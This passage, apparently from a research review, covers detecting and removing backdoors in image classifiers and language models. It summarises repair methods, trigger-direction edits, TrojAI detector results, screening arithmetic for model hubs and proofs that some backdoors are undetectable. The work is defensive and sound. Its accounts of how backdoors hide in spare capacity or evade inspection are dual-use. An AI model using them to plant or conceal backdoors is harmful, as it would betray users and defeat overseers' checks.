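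| SimCLR encoder, traffic signs | 81.1% / 98.8% | 75.5% / 0.5% | 77.6% / 1.7% |
| SimCLR encoder, house numbers | 63.1% / 98.7% | 57.4% / 65.6% | 64.1% / 10.3% |
| CLIP, Pascal VOC 2007 photographs | 71.2% / 99.9% | 70.1% / 99.1% | 75.1% / 1.5% |
| CLIP, CIFAR-10 | 70.0% / 99.4% | 62.5% / 99.1% | 41.6% / 1.3% |

The SimCLR encoders in the table learned from CIFAR-10. The CLIP rows show accuracy without any further training for the test in question.

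CLIP had the largest loss of accuracy. Its original 400 million training images are not public, so the repair used about 120,000 captioned photographs from another collection. Accuracy rose on Pascal VOC, whose images resemble those photographs, but fell by 28 points on the less similar CIFAR-10. The repair apparently removed some of the model's original abilities, and testing only on images similar to the repair photographs would not have revealed this loss.

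### Repairing a model without knowing whether it has a backdoor

Neither method shows whether the suspect model had a backdoor, because both produce a new model even when the suspect is clean. The two-stage method lowered the accuracy of a clean CIFAR-10 classifier from 93.1 to 91.1 per cent and of a clean ImageNet100 classifier from 84.3 to 81.4 per cent. Neural Cleanse, which checks for a backdoor first, correctly left both unchanged.

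Fitting a curve is also training, even though the suspect model's weights stay fixed at one end. On CIFAR-10, the two-stage method fits six curves, each with 200 passes over 2,500 images, for a total of 3 million image presentations. The suspect model's original training used 5 million.

Only someone who can add the trigger to test images can measure the fall in attack success. The researchers could do this because they had planted the backdoors. A user who doesn't know the trigger could run both the original and repaired models and investigate any input on which they disagree, but this would reveal a backdoor only after someone used the trigger. It would also produce many false alarms, because if a repair lowers accuracy by 9 points, as in the ImageNet100 example, the models must disagree on at least 9 per cent of ordinary images.

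A low attack success rate after repair may not last. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) examined straight paths between backdoored models and their repaired versions. Tests on images containing the trigger showed a barrier on every path, but many repaired models were still close enough to the original for further training to revive the backdoor. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (2026) warns of the same problem and adds that average accuracy can hide serious damage to individual classes.

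A simpler method merges models by averaging their weights instead of fitting a curve between them. *Here's a Free Lunch* (2024) merges a backdoored language model with several other models, which may have different backdoors of their own, in the hope of diluting each backdoor. *From Parameters to Feature Space*, however, describes attacks in which someone contributes a compromised model to a merge and the merged model inherits its backdoor.

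### Could the shape of a path reveal a backdoor?

No published study appears to detect backdoored models from the shape of a path alone. Without the trigger, an inspector can measure only clean error along the path, which is weak evidence of a backdoor. Zhao and colleagues found that clean error varied with the number of available images in a similar way whether the two endpoint models were clean or backdoored.

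The closest thing to a test comes from research on misleading clues in images. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) trained some networks on CIFAR-10 pictures with a small box whose position revealed the correct class, and others on pictures without it. The first group learned to rely on the box and the second on the pictured object. A low-error quadratic curve easily joined networks from the two groups, so such a curve is no evidence that two models work the same way.

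Straight paths were more informative, because error rose along them between the two kinds of network even after the researchers had matched up the neurons. Lubana and colleagues argue that such a barrier means the models rely on different features of the input. An inspector could therefore align a suspect model with a trusted one and look for a barrier between them, but clean models can also rely on different features, such as backgrounds and shapes. The absence of a barrier would not show that the suspect is clean, because fine-tuned models often have a low-error straight path back to their base model, and a backdoor added by fine-tuning might not raise the error on clean images along that path.

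Some detectors use related ideas without joining two models. *CLIBE* (2024) tests how a single text classifier responds to small changes in its weights. In backdoored models, these changes are more likely to make the classifier strongly favour the target label on many different inputs. *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks* (2024) studies paths between two images in a fixed network and uses their shape to recognise adversarial examples, so it detects suspicious inputs rather than backdoored models.

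## Whether the connections found cause the behaviour

Most of the patterns described so far come from comparing backdoored models with clean ones. Such a comparison can show that a pattern accompanies a backdoor, but not that the backdoor depends on it. The pattern may be part of the mechanism that turns the trigger into the payload, or it may be a by-product of the same training and play no part in the behaviour.

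A connection pattern that reliably accompanies a backdoor is enough to decide whether to reject a downloaded model. Repairing the model requires finding the connections that cause the behaviour, because removing ones that are only correlated with it leaves the backdoor working. To tell the two apart, researchers change the suspected part of the network and see whether the behaviour changes. Høyheim and colleagues cut the suspicious paths in their intrusion detector, and the trigger stopped working.

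### What an intervention can show

Such a test needs a measure of the backdoor's effect that leaves out everything else the trigger or the poisoning does. *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026) describes one that runs a clean and a poisoned model on the same input, with and without the trigger. In each of the four cases, it takes the target label's score minus the original label's score. For the toy road-sign network and a stop sign, these margins are:

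| | Without sticker | With sticker |
|---|---|---|
| Clean network | −3 | −3 |
| Backdoored network | −3 | 7 |

The sticker has no effect on the clean network, and the altered weights have no effect without the sticker, so the whole change of 10 is an interaction between the two. In practice, the trigger may slightly shift a clean model's answers, and poisoning may shift the answers to ordinary inputs. A successful repair should remove the interaction.

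However, removing a part that contributes to the backdoor may not change the network's behaviour. Suppose the attacker adds the toy network's hidden neuron twice, each time with an outgoing weight of 10. With the sticker, the speed-limit score is 22. Deleting either neuron lowers it to 12, which is still above the 5 for "stop". An experimenter who deleted one neuron at a time would therefore conclude that neither mattered, even though deleting both removes the backdoor.

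### Resetting the weights that hold the trace

In one such experiment, Khilar reset the scanned weights to their base-model values, and the backdoor remained 97 per cent effective. An owner who used the scan to choose which weights to reset would therefore have barely weakened the backdoor.

The scan skips the odd-numbered layers and the matrices that carry each layer's output, so the reset left much of the fine-tuning in place. Khilar also tried resetting whole blocks of layers. No block of four layers was necessary for the backdoor, but resetting enough layers, starting with the first, disabled it. This took 7, 9 and 15 layers in the three models tested.

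Khilar concludes that the scan detects a correlate of the backdoor behaviour. The results are also consistent with the scanned weights holding one of several overlapping copies of the mechanism, like one of the two neurons in the toy example. Either way, where the scan finds a pattern is a poor guide to which weights need repair.

A backdoor's trace in the weights can also remain after the backdoor is gone. Khilar completely removed the backdoor from one Qwen model by retraining its early layers on clean data, but the scan still ranked a trigger token first. An inspector would have flagged a model that no longer misbehaved, although its history would still be a reason for suspicion.

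### Removing the recovered word

Khilar had much better results with a different edit, which removed the direction of the token returned by the scan from the weights of the first six layers, so that those layers no longer responded to it. Khilar tested this edit on 17 models used to develop the method. A model passed if its attack success rate fell below 0.10 with little loss of accuracy or of general ability to predict text.

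| Change to the model | Attack success | Clean accuracy | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.00 | 0.87 | – |
| remove the recovered token | 0.14 | 0.82 | 14 |
| remove a random token | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0 |
| fine-tune once through clean data | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0 |

Removing a random token as a control weakened the backdoor by about a third, so part of the improvement comes from disturbing the early layers, whichever token is removed. The choice of token still made a large difference. In one of the failures, the scan returned "capital", which the task of naming capital cities depends on. Average clean accuracy for the five models with that trigger fell from 0.88 to 0.71.

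This edit probably succeeded where the reset failed because it blocks the trigger's word before the backdoor can use it, wherever the rest of the mechanism is. If so, it works much like deleting the word from the prompt. On the six models where deletion had cut attack success to 0.05, the edit cut it to an average of 0.10. The experiment confirms that the recovered word matters to the backdoor, but it doesn't locate the weights that produce the payload.

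### A trigger direction in vision transformers

The strongest causal evidence comes from image classifiers. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues, 2026) examines models that cut a picture into square patches and treat each patch as a token. An extra summary token collects information from the patches, and the model uses that token to classify the picture.

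The researchers took pairs of images that were identical except for the trigger. At each layer, they subtracted the activations for the clean image from those for the triggered one and averaged the differences:

r = average of (activations with trigger − activations without)

Whatever varies from picture to picture tends to cancel out, leaving a direction that represents the trigger. This calculation requires knowing the trigger, so the researchers present it as a way to study backdoors, not a defence.

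They first tested the direction by changing the activations while the model ran. Adding it to every token of clean images made the models choose the target class 93.7 per cent of the time on average. Subtracting it from triggered images raised the share labelled correctly from 2.1 to 53.8 per cent. The direction can therefore switch the backdoor on without the trigger, and partly switch it off when the trigger is present.

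They then removed the direction from the weights. With r scaled to length 1, the new version of each matrix is

W_new = W − r rᵀW.

This subtracts the part of the matrix's output that lies along r. If r is (0.6, 0.8) and a matrix would output (5, 0), the part along r has length 3. Subtracting 3 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (3.2, −2.4), which is at right angles to r. The researchers edited every matrix that writes to the model's running calculation, from the first embedding layer onwards, so no layer could add the direction back.

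The results below cover the 33 models whose backdoors originally worked at least 90 per cent of the time. Each cell gives the percentage before and after the edit.

| Dataset | Models | Attack success | Correct on triggered images | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12 | 97.6 / 0.3 | 2.3 / 84.6 | 95.4 / 93.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 13 | 96.9 / 15.9 | 2.6 / 51.4 | 78.6 / 78.0 |
| TinyImageNet | 8 | 99.0 / 1.3 | 0.8 / 56.4 | 70.7 / 70.4 |

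The edit lowered the success rate of every attack to below 5 per cent, except for one whose trigger blends a faint picture into the whole image. On CIFAR-100 with 5 per cent of the data poisoned, that attack's success rate fell only from 99.5 to 53.9 per cent.

Some damage doesn't show in the averages. In a CIFAR-100 model with the TrojanNN patch trigger, recall fell from 90 per cent to zero. This appears to be recall for the target class, which would mean the edited model no longer recognised any genuine members of that class. Overall accuracy fell only from 83.1 to 81.6 per cent, because the class is one of a hundred. In this model, the direction probably represented the target class as well as the trigger, and removing it disabled both. The TinyImageNet models mostly kept the class, so this doesn't explain the whole effect.

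### Patch triggers and distributed triggers

Karayalçin and colleagues also used the direction to find where in the network the trigger takes effect. They added it to one layer at a time, either to every token or only to the summary token. If adding the direction to the summary token alone produces the target class, information about the trigger normally reaches that token by that layer.

With fixed triggers, such as a patch in the corner or one picture blended into every image, adding the direction to every token worked from the earliest layers. Adding it to the summary token had little effect until later layers. The model apparently first detects separate pieces of the trigger at their own positions and combines them only after several layers.

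Subtler triggers that spread over the whole image reached the summary token earlier. WaNet, for example, warps the picture slightly, and SSBA adds a faint pattern that differs from image to image. The researchers suggest that the model can recognise such a trigger from any single image patch, so it doesn't have to combine information from different positions. For SSBA, the summary token began to matter at about the fifth or sixth of 12 layers on all three datasets. Two other transformer designs showed a similar contrast between a patch trigger and WaNet.

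An inspector who doesn't know the trigger can't calculate the direction this way, but adversarial examples might substitute for some subtle triggers. The researchers made small changes to clean CIFAR-100 images to fool the models and compared the resulting changes in activations with the trigger direction. For BPP, which slightly reduces the range of colours, a model with 10 per cent poisoning assigned 1,327 of 3,200 altered images to the target class. The activation changes for those images had an average cosine similarity to the trigger direction of 0.84 at the seventh layer, compared with 0.21 for the other images. For a visible patch, the average was 0.08 in both groups. The image changes therefore seem to activate the BPP backdoor but not the patch backdoor.

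### A detector for subtle triggers

The same study includes a weights-only detector that needs neither the trigger nor any images. It assumes that a backdoor creates a shortcut through which early layers write almost directly towards one class. The detector works as follows:

1. Take each class's row c_i from the output layer and multiply it by the output matrices W of the first few layers, giving c_iᵀW. A large entry means that an early layer can push strongly towards that class.
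2. Give each class a score, s_i, based on the entries whose absolute value exceeds a threshold t. The paper's formula counts these entries, while its text describes adding up their values.
3. Compare the two highest scores by calculating

Z = (s_top − s_second) / max(standard deviation of the other scores, t)

and flag the model if Z is above 3. The "other scores" are all except the highest.

For example, suppose t is 0.5 and five classes score 9, 5, 4, 4 and 3. The last four have a standard deviation of about 0.7, so Z is 4/0.7, or about 5.7, and the detector flags the first class.

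The detector caught WaNet and BPP easily, but SSBA was often borderline and patch triggers such as TrojanNN left no clear signal. This fits the finding that patch triggers reach the summary token later. However, the detector doesn't measure the trigger direction itself, so successfully removing that direction isn't evidence that the detector finds the mechanism.

Checking one model takes about a minute. The researchers tried many combinations of threshold and number of layers, but an inspector would have to choose these settings without knowing whether the model has a backdoor. WaNet stood out under many of the combinations, and SSBA under fewer. The researchers give no false-positive rate for clean models, so it isn't clear how much to trust an alarm from this detector.

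### Splitting a network into working parts

Calculating a trigger direction requires knowing the trigger, and Khilar's edit requires a good guess at one of the trigger's words. Parameter decomposition instead starts with all of a network's weights and splits them into simple components, and an inspector then works out what each one does. If a backdoor had its own components, the inspector could in principle remove them and test whether the behaviour disappeared.

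Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, give three requirements for a good decomposition:

- the components add up to the original weights;
- the network needs as few of them as possible for any one input;
- each component is as simple as possible.

Parameter decomposition expresses each weight matrix as a sum of parts u vᵀ, each of which reads one direction of the input and writes to one direction of the output. The singular value decomposition has the same form, but it separates the parts by strength and keeps them at right angles. Parameter decomposition separates them by when the network uses them, and it can have more parts than the matrix has rows or columns.

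To decide whether a component is in use, the method trains a small network to predict its causal importance, g, for each input. A value of 1 means that the component must stay, and 0 means that any amount of it can go. The method then multiplies the component by

m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A component with g = 1 always keeps its full strength, while one with g = 0 can end up anywhere between absent and complete. Training rewards low values of g but penalises any change in the model's output.

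Because r differs for every component, the test covers many combinations of removals, so it can detect redundant mechanisms. If the method gave both duplicate neurons in the toy network an importance of 0, some combinations would remove nearly all of both, and the triggered answer would change. The method would therefore have to mark at least one of them as important. Deleting one neuron at a time would not reveal that either matters.

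Bushnaq and colleagues tested the method on toy models with known mechanisms and recovered those mechanisms. In May 2026, researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire extended it to a small language model. Their version, described in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026), also searches for the combinations of components whose removal does the most damage, since random removals may miss them. It makes explicit a fourth requirement, that removing any combination of supposedly unimportant components should leave the output unchanged.

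### Ten thousand components in a small language model

The model had four layers and 67 million parameters. The researchers split 24 weight matrices into 38,912 possible components, of which the model used 9,972. On average, it needed 205 of them at each position in the text. They left out the embeddings, where some backdoors store part of their mechanism.

The researchers then traced how components affect one another. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. One route carries information that "princess" is female through attention in the last layer, and another detects that a pronoun may follow "lost". Removing one component from the first route changed the model's top prediction to "his", which is good evidence that the component helps cause the model to predict "her".

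A short path through a network can be an incomplete explanation of its behaviour. When the researchers removed all but six components, the probability of "her" rose to 0.895. But when they searched for the most damaging way to remove only some of the others, the probability fell below 0.0005. A more robust explanation required 150 components, and even then the worst removals lowered the probability to 0.443. A short path from a trigger to its payload could likewise be only part of a backdoor.

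In the experiment closest to repairing a backdoor, the researchers edited how the model completes emoticons. They changed the output direction of one component that responds to an emoticon's opening character, so that the model completed the emoticon as a surprised face. This changed a conditional response without retraining. However, they chose an example that suited the method, and a low-rank adapter trained on 947 examples had fewer side effects.

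The decomposition is also only approximate. The gap between the original and altered models' predictions (the KL divergence) was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for damaging removals, but 40.2 after 320 steps. Some components that the method labels unimportant therefore matter in combination.

### No test on a backdoor yet

Parameter decomposition is only a candidate method for this purpose so far, because neither study tests it on a backdoored model and there appears to be no published test elsewhere.

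The main difficulty is probably that the method learns which components matter from the text it processes, and that text would not include the trigger. The components and a small remainder must add up to the original matrices, so together they would still contain the backdoor's weights. But nothing in the training would group those weights into one recognisable component.

An inspector with a candidate trigger, perhaps from Khilar's scan or Microsoft's scanner, could include it in the text used for the decomposition. Braun and colleagues also suggest decomposing only the weight difference produced by fine-tuning. Either approach might show which components carry the trigger's signal, so that the inspector could remove them to test whether they cause the behaviour.

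## Performance on larger models and in screening model hubs

Researchers tested most of the detectors described so far on models they had trained themselves, many of them small. Public model hubs are a harder setting because the models are larger and more varied, their makers are often unknown, and almost all of the models are probably clean. TrojAI, the US intelligence programme whose models appeared in several earlier experiments, provides the broadest evidence on how detectors perform on unseen models.

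### How TrojAI tested detectors

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, announced its TrojAI programme in 2019 and began work in 2020. Reese and colleagues explain that it was meant for organisations that acquire finished models from others and have little or no control over their training. In 2022, IARPA extended the programme to more types of model and to removing backdoors.

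The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the tests in rounds. For each round, the evaluators trained a new collection of models, about half of them with backdoors, and usually split it into three sets. They released the training set to the research teams and kept the test and holdout sets hidden. Each team submitted its detector as a self-contained software package, which NIST ran on its own machines with no internet connection. The team then received a score, based first on cross-entropy and later on AUROC.

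Teams could submit about twice a day, so they could have tuned a detector to the test set by trial and error. The holdout set checked for this. In one image round that the evaluators studied closely, detectors often did better on the released models than on the hidden ones, but not significantly better on the test set than on the holdout set.

Altogether, the evaluators produced 19,264 models for the programme:

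| Task | Models | Average size of a model |
|---|---|---|
| Text tasks, such as sentiment and question answering | 6,882 | 158 MB |
| Image classification | 6,790 | 154 MB |
| Cybersecurity, such as recognising malware | 2,568 | 17 MB |
| Reinforcement learning | 1,912 | 32 MB |
| Object detection | 918 | 226 MB |
| Large language models | 194 | 4,203 MB |

The largest language models in TrojAI's collection had 9 billion parameters. But large language models make up only 1 per cent of the collection, so most of TrojAI's evidence concerns much smaller networks.

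### What weight analysis achieved

Several teams trained classifiers on the weights of the released models, including the team behind linear weight classification. Another team, from the International Computer Science Institute, used simpler features. For each layer, it calculated statistics such as the mean, the largest value, the norm and the singular values, and gave them to a standard classifier such as a random forest. Reese and colleagues report its results for seven rounds, arranged here by average model size:

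| Round and task | Average size of a model | AUROC | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, malware in PDF files | 0.2 MB | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| 14, reinforcement learning | 0.3 MB | 0.99 | 0.09 |
| 17, Android malware | 8 MB | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| 18, botnet traffic | 61 MB | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| 16, reinforcement learning | 69 MB | 0.95 | 0.23 |
| 13, object detection | 295 MB | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| 15, question answering | 572 MB | 0.95 | 0.09 |

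The detector was almost perfect on the three collections of very small models and less accurate on the other four. In round 18, its cross-entropy was worse than the 0.69 it would have scored by giving every model a 50 per cent probability of having a backdoor, which means it gave a high probability to the wrong answer for some models.

Model size doesn't fully explain the differences in performance, however. The question-answering models were the largest of the seven groups, yet the AUROC for them was 0.95. Another team, using a different approach, also had difficulty with the botnet traffic models and scored 0.71 on one set of them.

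Larger models also took longer to inspect. The detector took between 9 and 50 minutes to check all the models in each of six rounds, but 34 hours in the object-detection round, where it extracted many features and decomposed many large matrices. Model size was also a problem for a team from SRI International that used a network to read raw weights instead of summary statistics. On the PDF models, switching from summaries to raw weights raised the team's AUROC from 0.67 to 0.80. But the team tested the raw-weight version only on those models, because analysing ten layers of 1,000 by 1,000 weights would have needed more than the 24 gigabytes of memory on its graphics card.

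Overall, the programme found that weight analysis works best on smaller models, when the inspector has a reference set of similar models to learn from, and becomes much less effective on large, complex ones. Reese and colleagues write that trigger inversion, which tries to reconstruct the trigger by running the model, was arguably more successful, especially as models grew.

None of the weight-analysis results tabulated for TrojAI comes from a large language model, so the decline at that scale is partly an extrapolation. Lelle's adapter detector did much worse at 7 billion parameters than at 1.5 billion, which is consistent with such a decline.

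Two teams using other methods reached an AUROC of 1.00 in the first round on large language models, but that round had only 12 test models, whose backdoors worked more than 95 per cent of the time. The evaluators then ran the four best detectors on models with less reliable backdoors. Their scores varied widely, and the worst was close to random guessing. In the question-answering round, a similar change reduced the median AUROC by less than 0.05.

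### Why spare capacity might hide a backdoor

The International Computer Science Institute team also varied model size while keeping the dataset and trigger type the same. Detection accuracy fell as the models grew. Reese and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from this, because a larger model also produces more features, and a classifier with more features needs more labelled models to learn from. Backdoors may also be easier to detect in some architectures than in others, regardless of size.

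Their proposed explanation is spare capacity. A network that needs nearly all its weights for a difficult task can't hold a backdoor without noticeable changes. A large network with an easy task has many weights it hardly uses, so a backdoor can consist of small changes to many of them.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose the trigger has to add 10 points to the target class's score, and does so through k connections that each carry a signal of 1. Each of those weights must then rise by 10/k. If ordinary weights vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, the changes compare with that variation as follows:

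| Connections used | Rise in each weight | Rise in standard deviations | Sum of all the rises, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 32 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 3.2 |
| 100,000 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.3 |

The last column assumes that the inspector knows which weights to add up. The backdoor always contributes 10 to the sum, but the sum's ordinary variation, 0.1√k, grows with the number of connections, k. With 100,000 connections, the variation is about 32, so even an inspector with that knowledge could not reliably detect the backdoor.

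The calculation shows only what spare capacity allows, and training may produce something different. One small TrojAI experiment, which measured how fully tiny networks used their neurons, gave the opposite result. The backdoor was easy to notice when the task was to separate simple shapes, but not when it was to separate two spirals, which is harder. However, the spiral backdoor affected both classes instead of one, so the difference may not come from task difficulty alone.

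### A detector built by an AI agent

Changes to a large model can also be concentrated, which makes them easier to find. In *Lazare, veni foras* (2026), Zeng, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft tested ways to recognise language models with backdoors inserted by editing their weights. They used 114 edited checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) and 103 unedited public ones. The edited checkpoints were all versions of three models with 8 to 31 billion parameters.

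An AI agent built a detector that needs no copy of the original model. The detector is a logistic regression on five measurements of a checkpoint's weights. The researchers trained it on 151 of the checkpoints and tested it on the other 66. It flagged 32 of the 35 edited test checkpoints (91.4 per cent) and 3 of the 31 clean ones (9.7 per cent).

The false-positive rate depends partly on knowing how the attack works. Three of the detector's five measurements came from the researchers' analysis of how the edits work, so an inspector looking for an unfamiliar kind of edit would not have them. The other two came from studying how AI models had recognised edited checkpoints. With only those two, the detector still found 91.4 per cent of the edited checkpoints but flagged 32.3 per cent of the clean ones.

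The test also included only 31 clean checkpoints, so the true false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 26 per cent. Zeng and colleagues split the checkpoints at random, so versions of the same edited model could appear in both the training and test sets, which probably made the test easier. They acknowledge that the test covers only one family of edits.

They also asked two AI models to inspect every checkpoint directly. Each could examine the weights and run the model for up to two hours, but had no reference copy and no hints about the backdoor.

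| Inspector | Edited checkpoints judged edited | Clean checkpoints judged edited |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | 72.8% | 1.0% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.1% | 1.9% |

Astra and Opus both raised far fewer false alarms than the detector but missed more of the edits. Astra gave no verdict on 102 of the 103 clean checkpoints and never declared any checkpoint clean. Opus declared 96 of the clean checkpoints clean, but also 47 of the 114 edited ones. A hub that accepted every model Opus declared clean would have accepted many with backdoors.

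### Screening 100,000 models

Suppose a hub hosts 100,000 models and 100 of them have backdoors. This share, 1 in 1,000, is an assumption, since nobody has measured the real one. If the agent-built detector performed as well on these models as it did in the test, it would produce

100 × 0.914 ≈ 91 correct alarms

99,900 × 0.097 ≈ 9,690 false alarms.

Only 91 of about 9,781 alarms would be real, or 0.9 per cent. The detector would also miss about nine backdoors.

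The screening would still be useful, because it would reduce the number of models that need a closer look by about 90 per cent while flagging most of the backdoored ones. Among unflagged models, the share with a backdoor would fall from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 10,000. But a hub couldn't reasonably remove every flagged model, because more than 99 per cent of them would be harmless.

The result depends heavily on the assumed number of backdoors:

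| Backdoored models among 100,000 | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9,699 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 91 | 9,690 | 0.9% |
| 1,000 | 914 | 9,603 | 8.7% |
| 50,000 | 45,700 | 4,850 | 90% |

The last row has roughly the same proportion of backdoored models as TrojAI's collections, so a detector that looks dependable on those collections could still produce mostly false alarms on a hub if backdoored models are much rarer there.

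There are two ways to improve the result. The hub could run a second check on the flagged models and keep only those that fail both, or it could use a detector with a lower false-positive rate. With 100 backdoored models, the effects would be:

| Screening method | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| one check, 9.7% false positives | 91 | 9,690 | 0.9% |
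| two independent checks with the same rates | 84 | 940 | 8.2% |
| three independent checks with the same rates | 76 | 91 | 46% |
| one check, 1% false positives | 91 | 999 | 8.4% |
| one check, 0.1% false positives | 91 | 100 | 48% |
| one check, 0.01% false positives | 91 | 10 | 90% |

Each extra check removes about 90 per cent of the remaining false alarms but also misses some real backdoors. After three checks, the hub would have missed 24 of the 100. The last three rows assume that the detection rate stays at 91.4 per cent, but raising a detector's threshold to reduce false alarms usually makes it miss more backdoors.

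Testers also need many clean models to show that a false-positive rate is low enough. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 0.1 per cent, they would need to test about 3,000 clean models without a false alarm.

### What counts as an independent check

Two checks are independent here if a clean model that fails the first is no more likely than other clean models to fail the second. If the second check also flagged half of the first one's false alarms, 4,845 false alarms would remain, and fewer than 2 per cent of the models flagged by both checks would have backdoors.

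GPT-6 Astra could inspect the models that the agent-built detector flags, but the two checks probably make some of the same mistakes, because two of the detector's five measurements came from studying how AI models recognise edited checkpoints. If their errors were independent, Astra would confirm about 67 of the 91 correct alarms and only 94 of the 9,690 false ones, so about 41 per cent of the remaining alarms would be real. Inspecting only the flagged models would take at most about 20,000 hours of agent time, compared with 200,000 for the whole hub.

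Reese and colleagues suggest using weight analysis to select suspicious models and trigger inversion to examine them. Once the classifier is trained, weight analysis takes little compute, so the hub can reserve the compute-intensive trigger inversion for suspicious models. Trigger inversion can also produce a candidate trigger for a person to test, while a weight classifier gives only a probability.

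Even these checks can make the same mistakes. TrojAI's evaluators found that clean models sometimes learn misleading shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass. Such a shortcut can behave much like a backdoor, so reconstructing a "trigger" for it would seem to confirm a false alarm. The evaluators also found that combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from the same team, although the benefit on the holdout models varied.

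Another possible second check is the scanner in Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), which prompts a model to repeat memorised training data. It uses very different evidence, so the two checks may raise false alarms on different models. However, the scanner might miss backdoors that someone inserted by editing the weights, because such a model may not have memorised any poisoned examples. In that case, raising an alarm only when a model fails both checks would discard many correct alarms.

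### Comparing a model with its declared base

Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a researcher on the Microsoft study, argues that reliable detection requires comparing a model with its original weights. He adds that no scan can prove beyond doubt that a model is safe (quoted in Pogorelec, 2026, *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*).

His own team's detector did find 91.4 per cent of the edits without the original weights, which is useful evidence about a single suspicious model. But it also flagged nearly a tenth of clean models, and the screening calculation shows that with this error rate it can't settle which models on a hub are safe. All the study's detection tests ran without a reference, so they don't show how much better a comparison with the original weights would do.

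The case for comparing two models' weights is strongest when a publisher says that one is an exact copy of the other. Every weight should then be identical, so a single difference disproves the claim. The inspector needs no training models or threshold.

Most models on a hub are not exact copies, though. Fine-tuning and quantisation (storing weights with fewer digits to save memory) both change most weights a little. Zeng and colleagues advise hubs to look for a few weight vectors that have changed a lot. Suppose fine-tuning changed nearly all of a layer's 10,000 weight vectors by 1 or 2 per cent of their length, but changed five by 80 per cent. Those five would be worth investigating, even if they looked normal beside the other vectors in the suspect model.

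Comparing a model with its base model can also help reveal a backdoor spread over many weights, because it removes most of the ordinary variation. In the earlier example with 100,000 connections, the backdoor's combined effect was only 0.3 standard deviations. If ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights by a standard deviation of only 0.001, instead of the 0.1 in that example, the same effect becomes 32 standard deviations. But the inspector would still have to know which weights to add up.

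If the publisher names an unrelated model as the base, large differences almost everywhere will expose the false claim. If the publisher names no base, a hub could ask for one before hosting the model. Zeng and colleagues recommend that hubs display a model's origin and audit status before anyone downloads it, and warn users that passing an audit doesn't guarantee safety.

Organisations that run models themselves can make the same comparison. According to Pogorelec, Microsoft's threat intelligence team recommends checking every checkpoint against its declared base before deployment and after each update, because an intruder or employee could alter a model that was clean when it arrived. The team also recommends limiting what an AI agent can do, for example by running its code in an isolated environment and requiring human approval for risky actions. These limits reduce the harm from a backdoor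 that every check has missed.

Digital signatures can make it easier to trace a model to its base model. A developer can sign a record of the model's origin, earlier versions and fine-tuning, so that a recipient can confirm who signed it and detect any later change. But as *Lazare, veni foras* points out, a signature doesn't show that the model was safe when the developer signed it.

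## What proofs and adaptive attackers show about the limits

Every detector described so far relies on some difference between backdoored and clean models. Cryptographers have proved that, for certain networks, an attacker can insert a backdoor that no efficient test can detect, even with access to every weight. Other proofs are more favourable to inspectors, but they assume a weaker attacker or a better-informed inspector.

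### What "undetectable" means

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The classifier is accurate, but the company keeps a secret key that lets it work out how to change any application slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the requested amount, so that the classifier approves it. The company could then sell this service to applicants.

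Suppose the bank receives either this classifier or an honestly trained one, and runs a test that either raises an alarm or doesn't. The test's advantage is the gap between its true-positive and false-positive rates:

advantage = |Pr[alarm | backdoored] − Pr[alarm | clean]|

The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test, including those nobody has invented yet, has a negligible advantage. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. If no threshold gives an advantage above ε, the AUROC can't exceed 0.5 + ε − ε²/2, so an advantage of at most 0.01 means an AUROC of at most 0.51.

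A backdoor can be undetectable to someone who can only submit inputs and see the outputs, or even to someone who has all the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues show that an attacker can add the first, weaker kind to any classifier, provided that secure digital signatures exist. Someone without access to the weights then can't find a single input on which the original and backdoored classifiers disagree. But the method isn't designed to hide the added parts from someone who examines the weights.

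### The 2022 result for inspectors with all the weights

The stronger guarantee covers networks with one hidden layer of random weights that applies either a cosine function or max(0, s). The attacker follows the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Even an inspector who sees the weights, the training data and those random numbers can't efficiently detect the tampering.

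Both proofs depend on unproven assumptions that certain problems are hard. For the cosine networks, the problem is finding approximately shortest vectors in arbitrary lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. For the other type, it is sparse principal component analysis, which here means detecting that data vary slightly more than expected along one direction involving only a few of many coordinates. This second problem resembles searching a weight matrix for an unusual direction, and if the assumption holds, no efficient search of that kind can work in these networks.

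Goldwasser and colleagues call the result a proof of concept. Most networks have more layers than the ones it covers, and training usually changes the weights in every layer from their random starting values. Whether these backdoors would survive such training is an open question. A weakness of the cosine version is that people without the key can efficiently find input changes that work at least as well as the attacker's.

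The proofs rule out detection but not every defence. A bank could prevent this attack by supplying the random numbers itself and requiring proof that the company had used them correctly. It could also add random noise to each application before classifying it, but this works only if the noise is larger than the attacker's change.

### Pretrained classifiers and unlimited computing power

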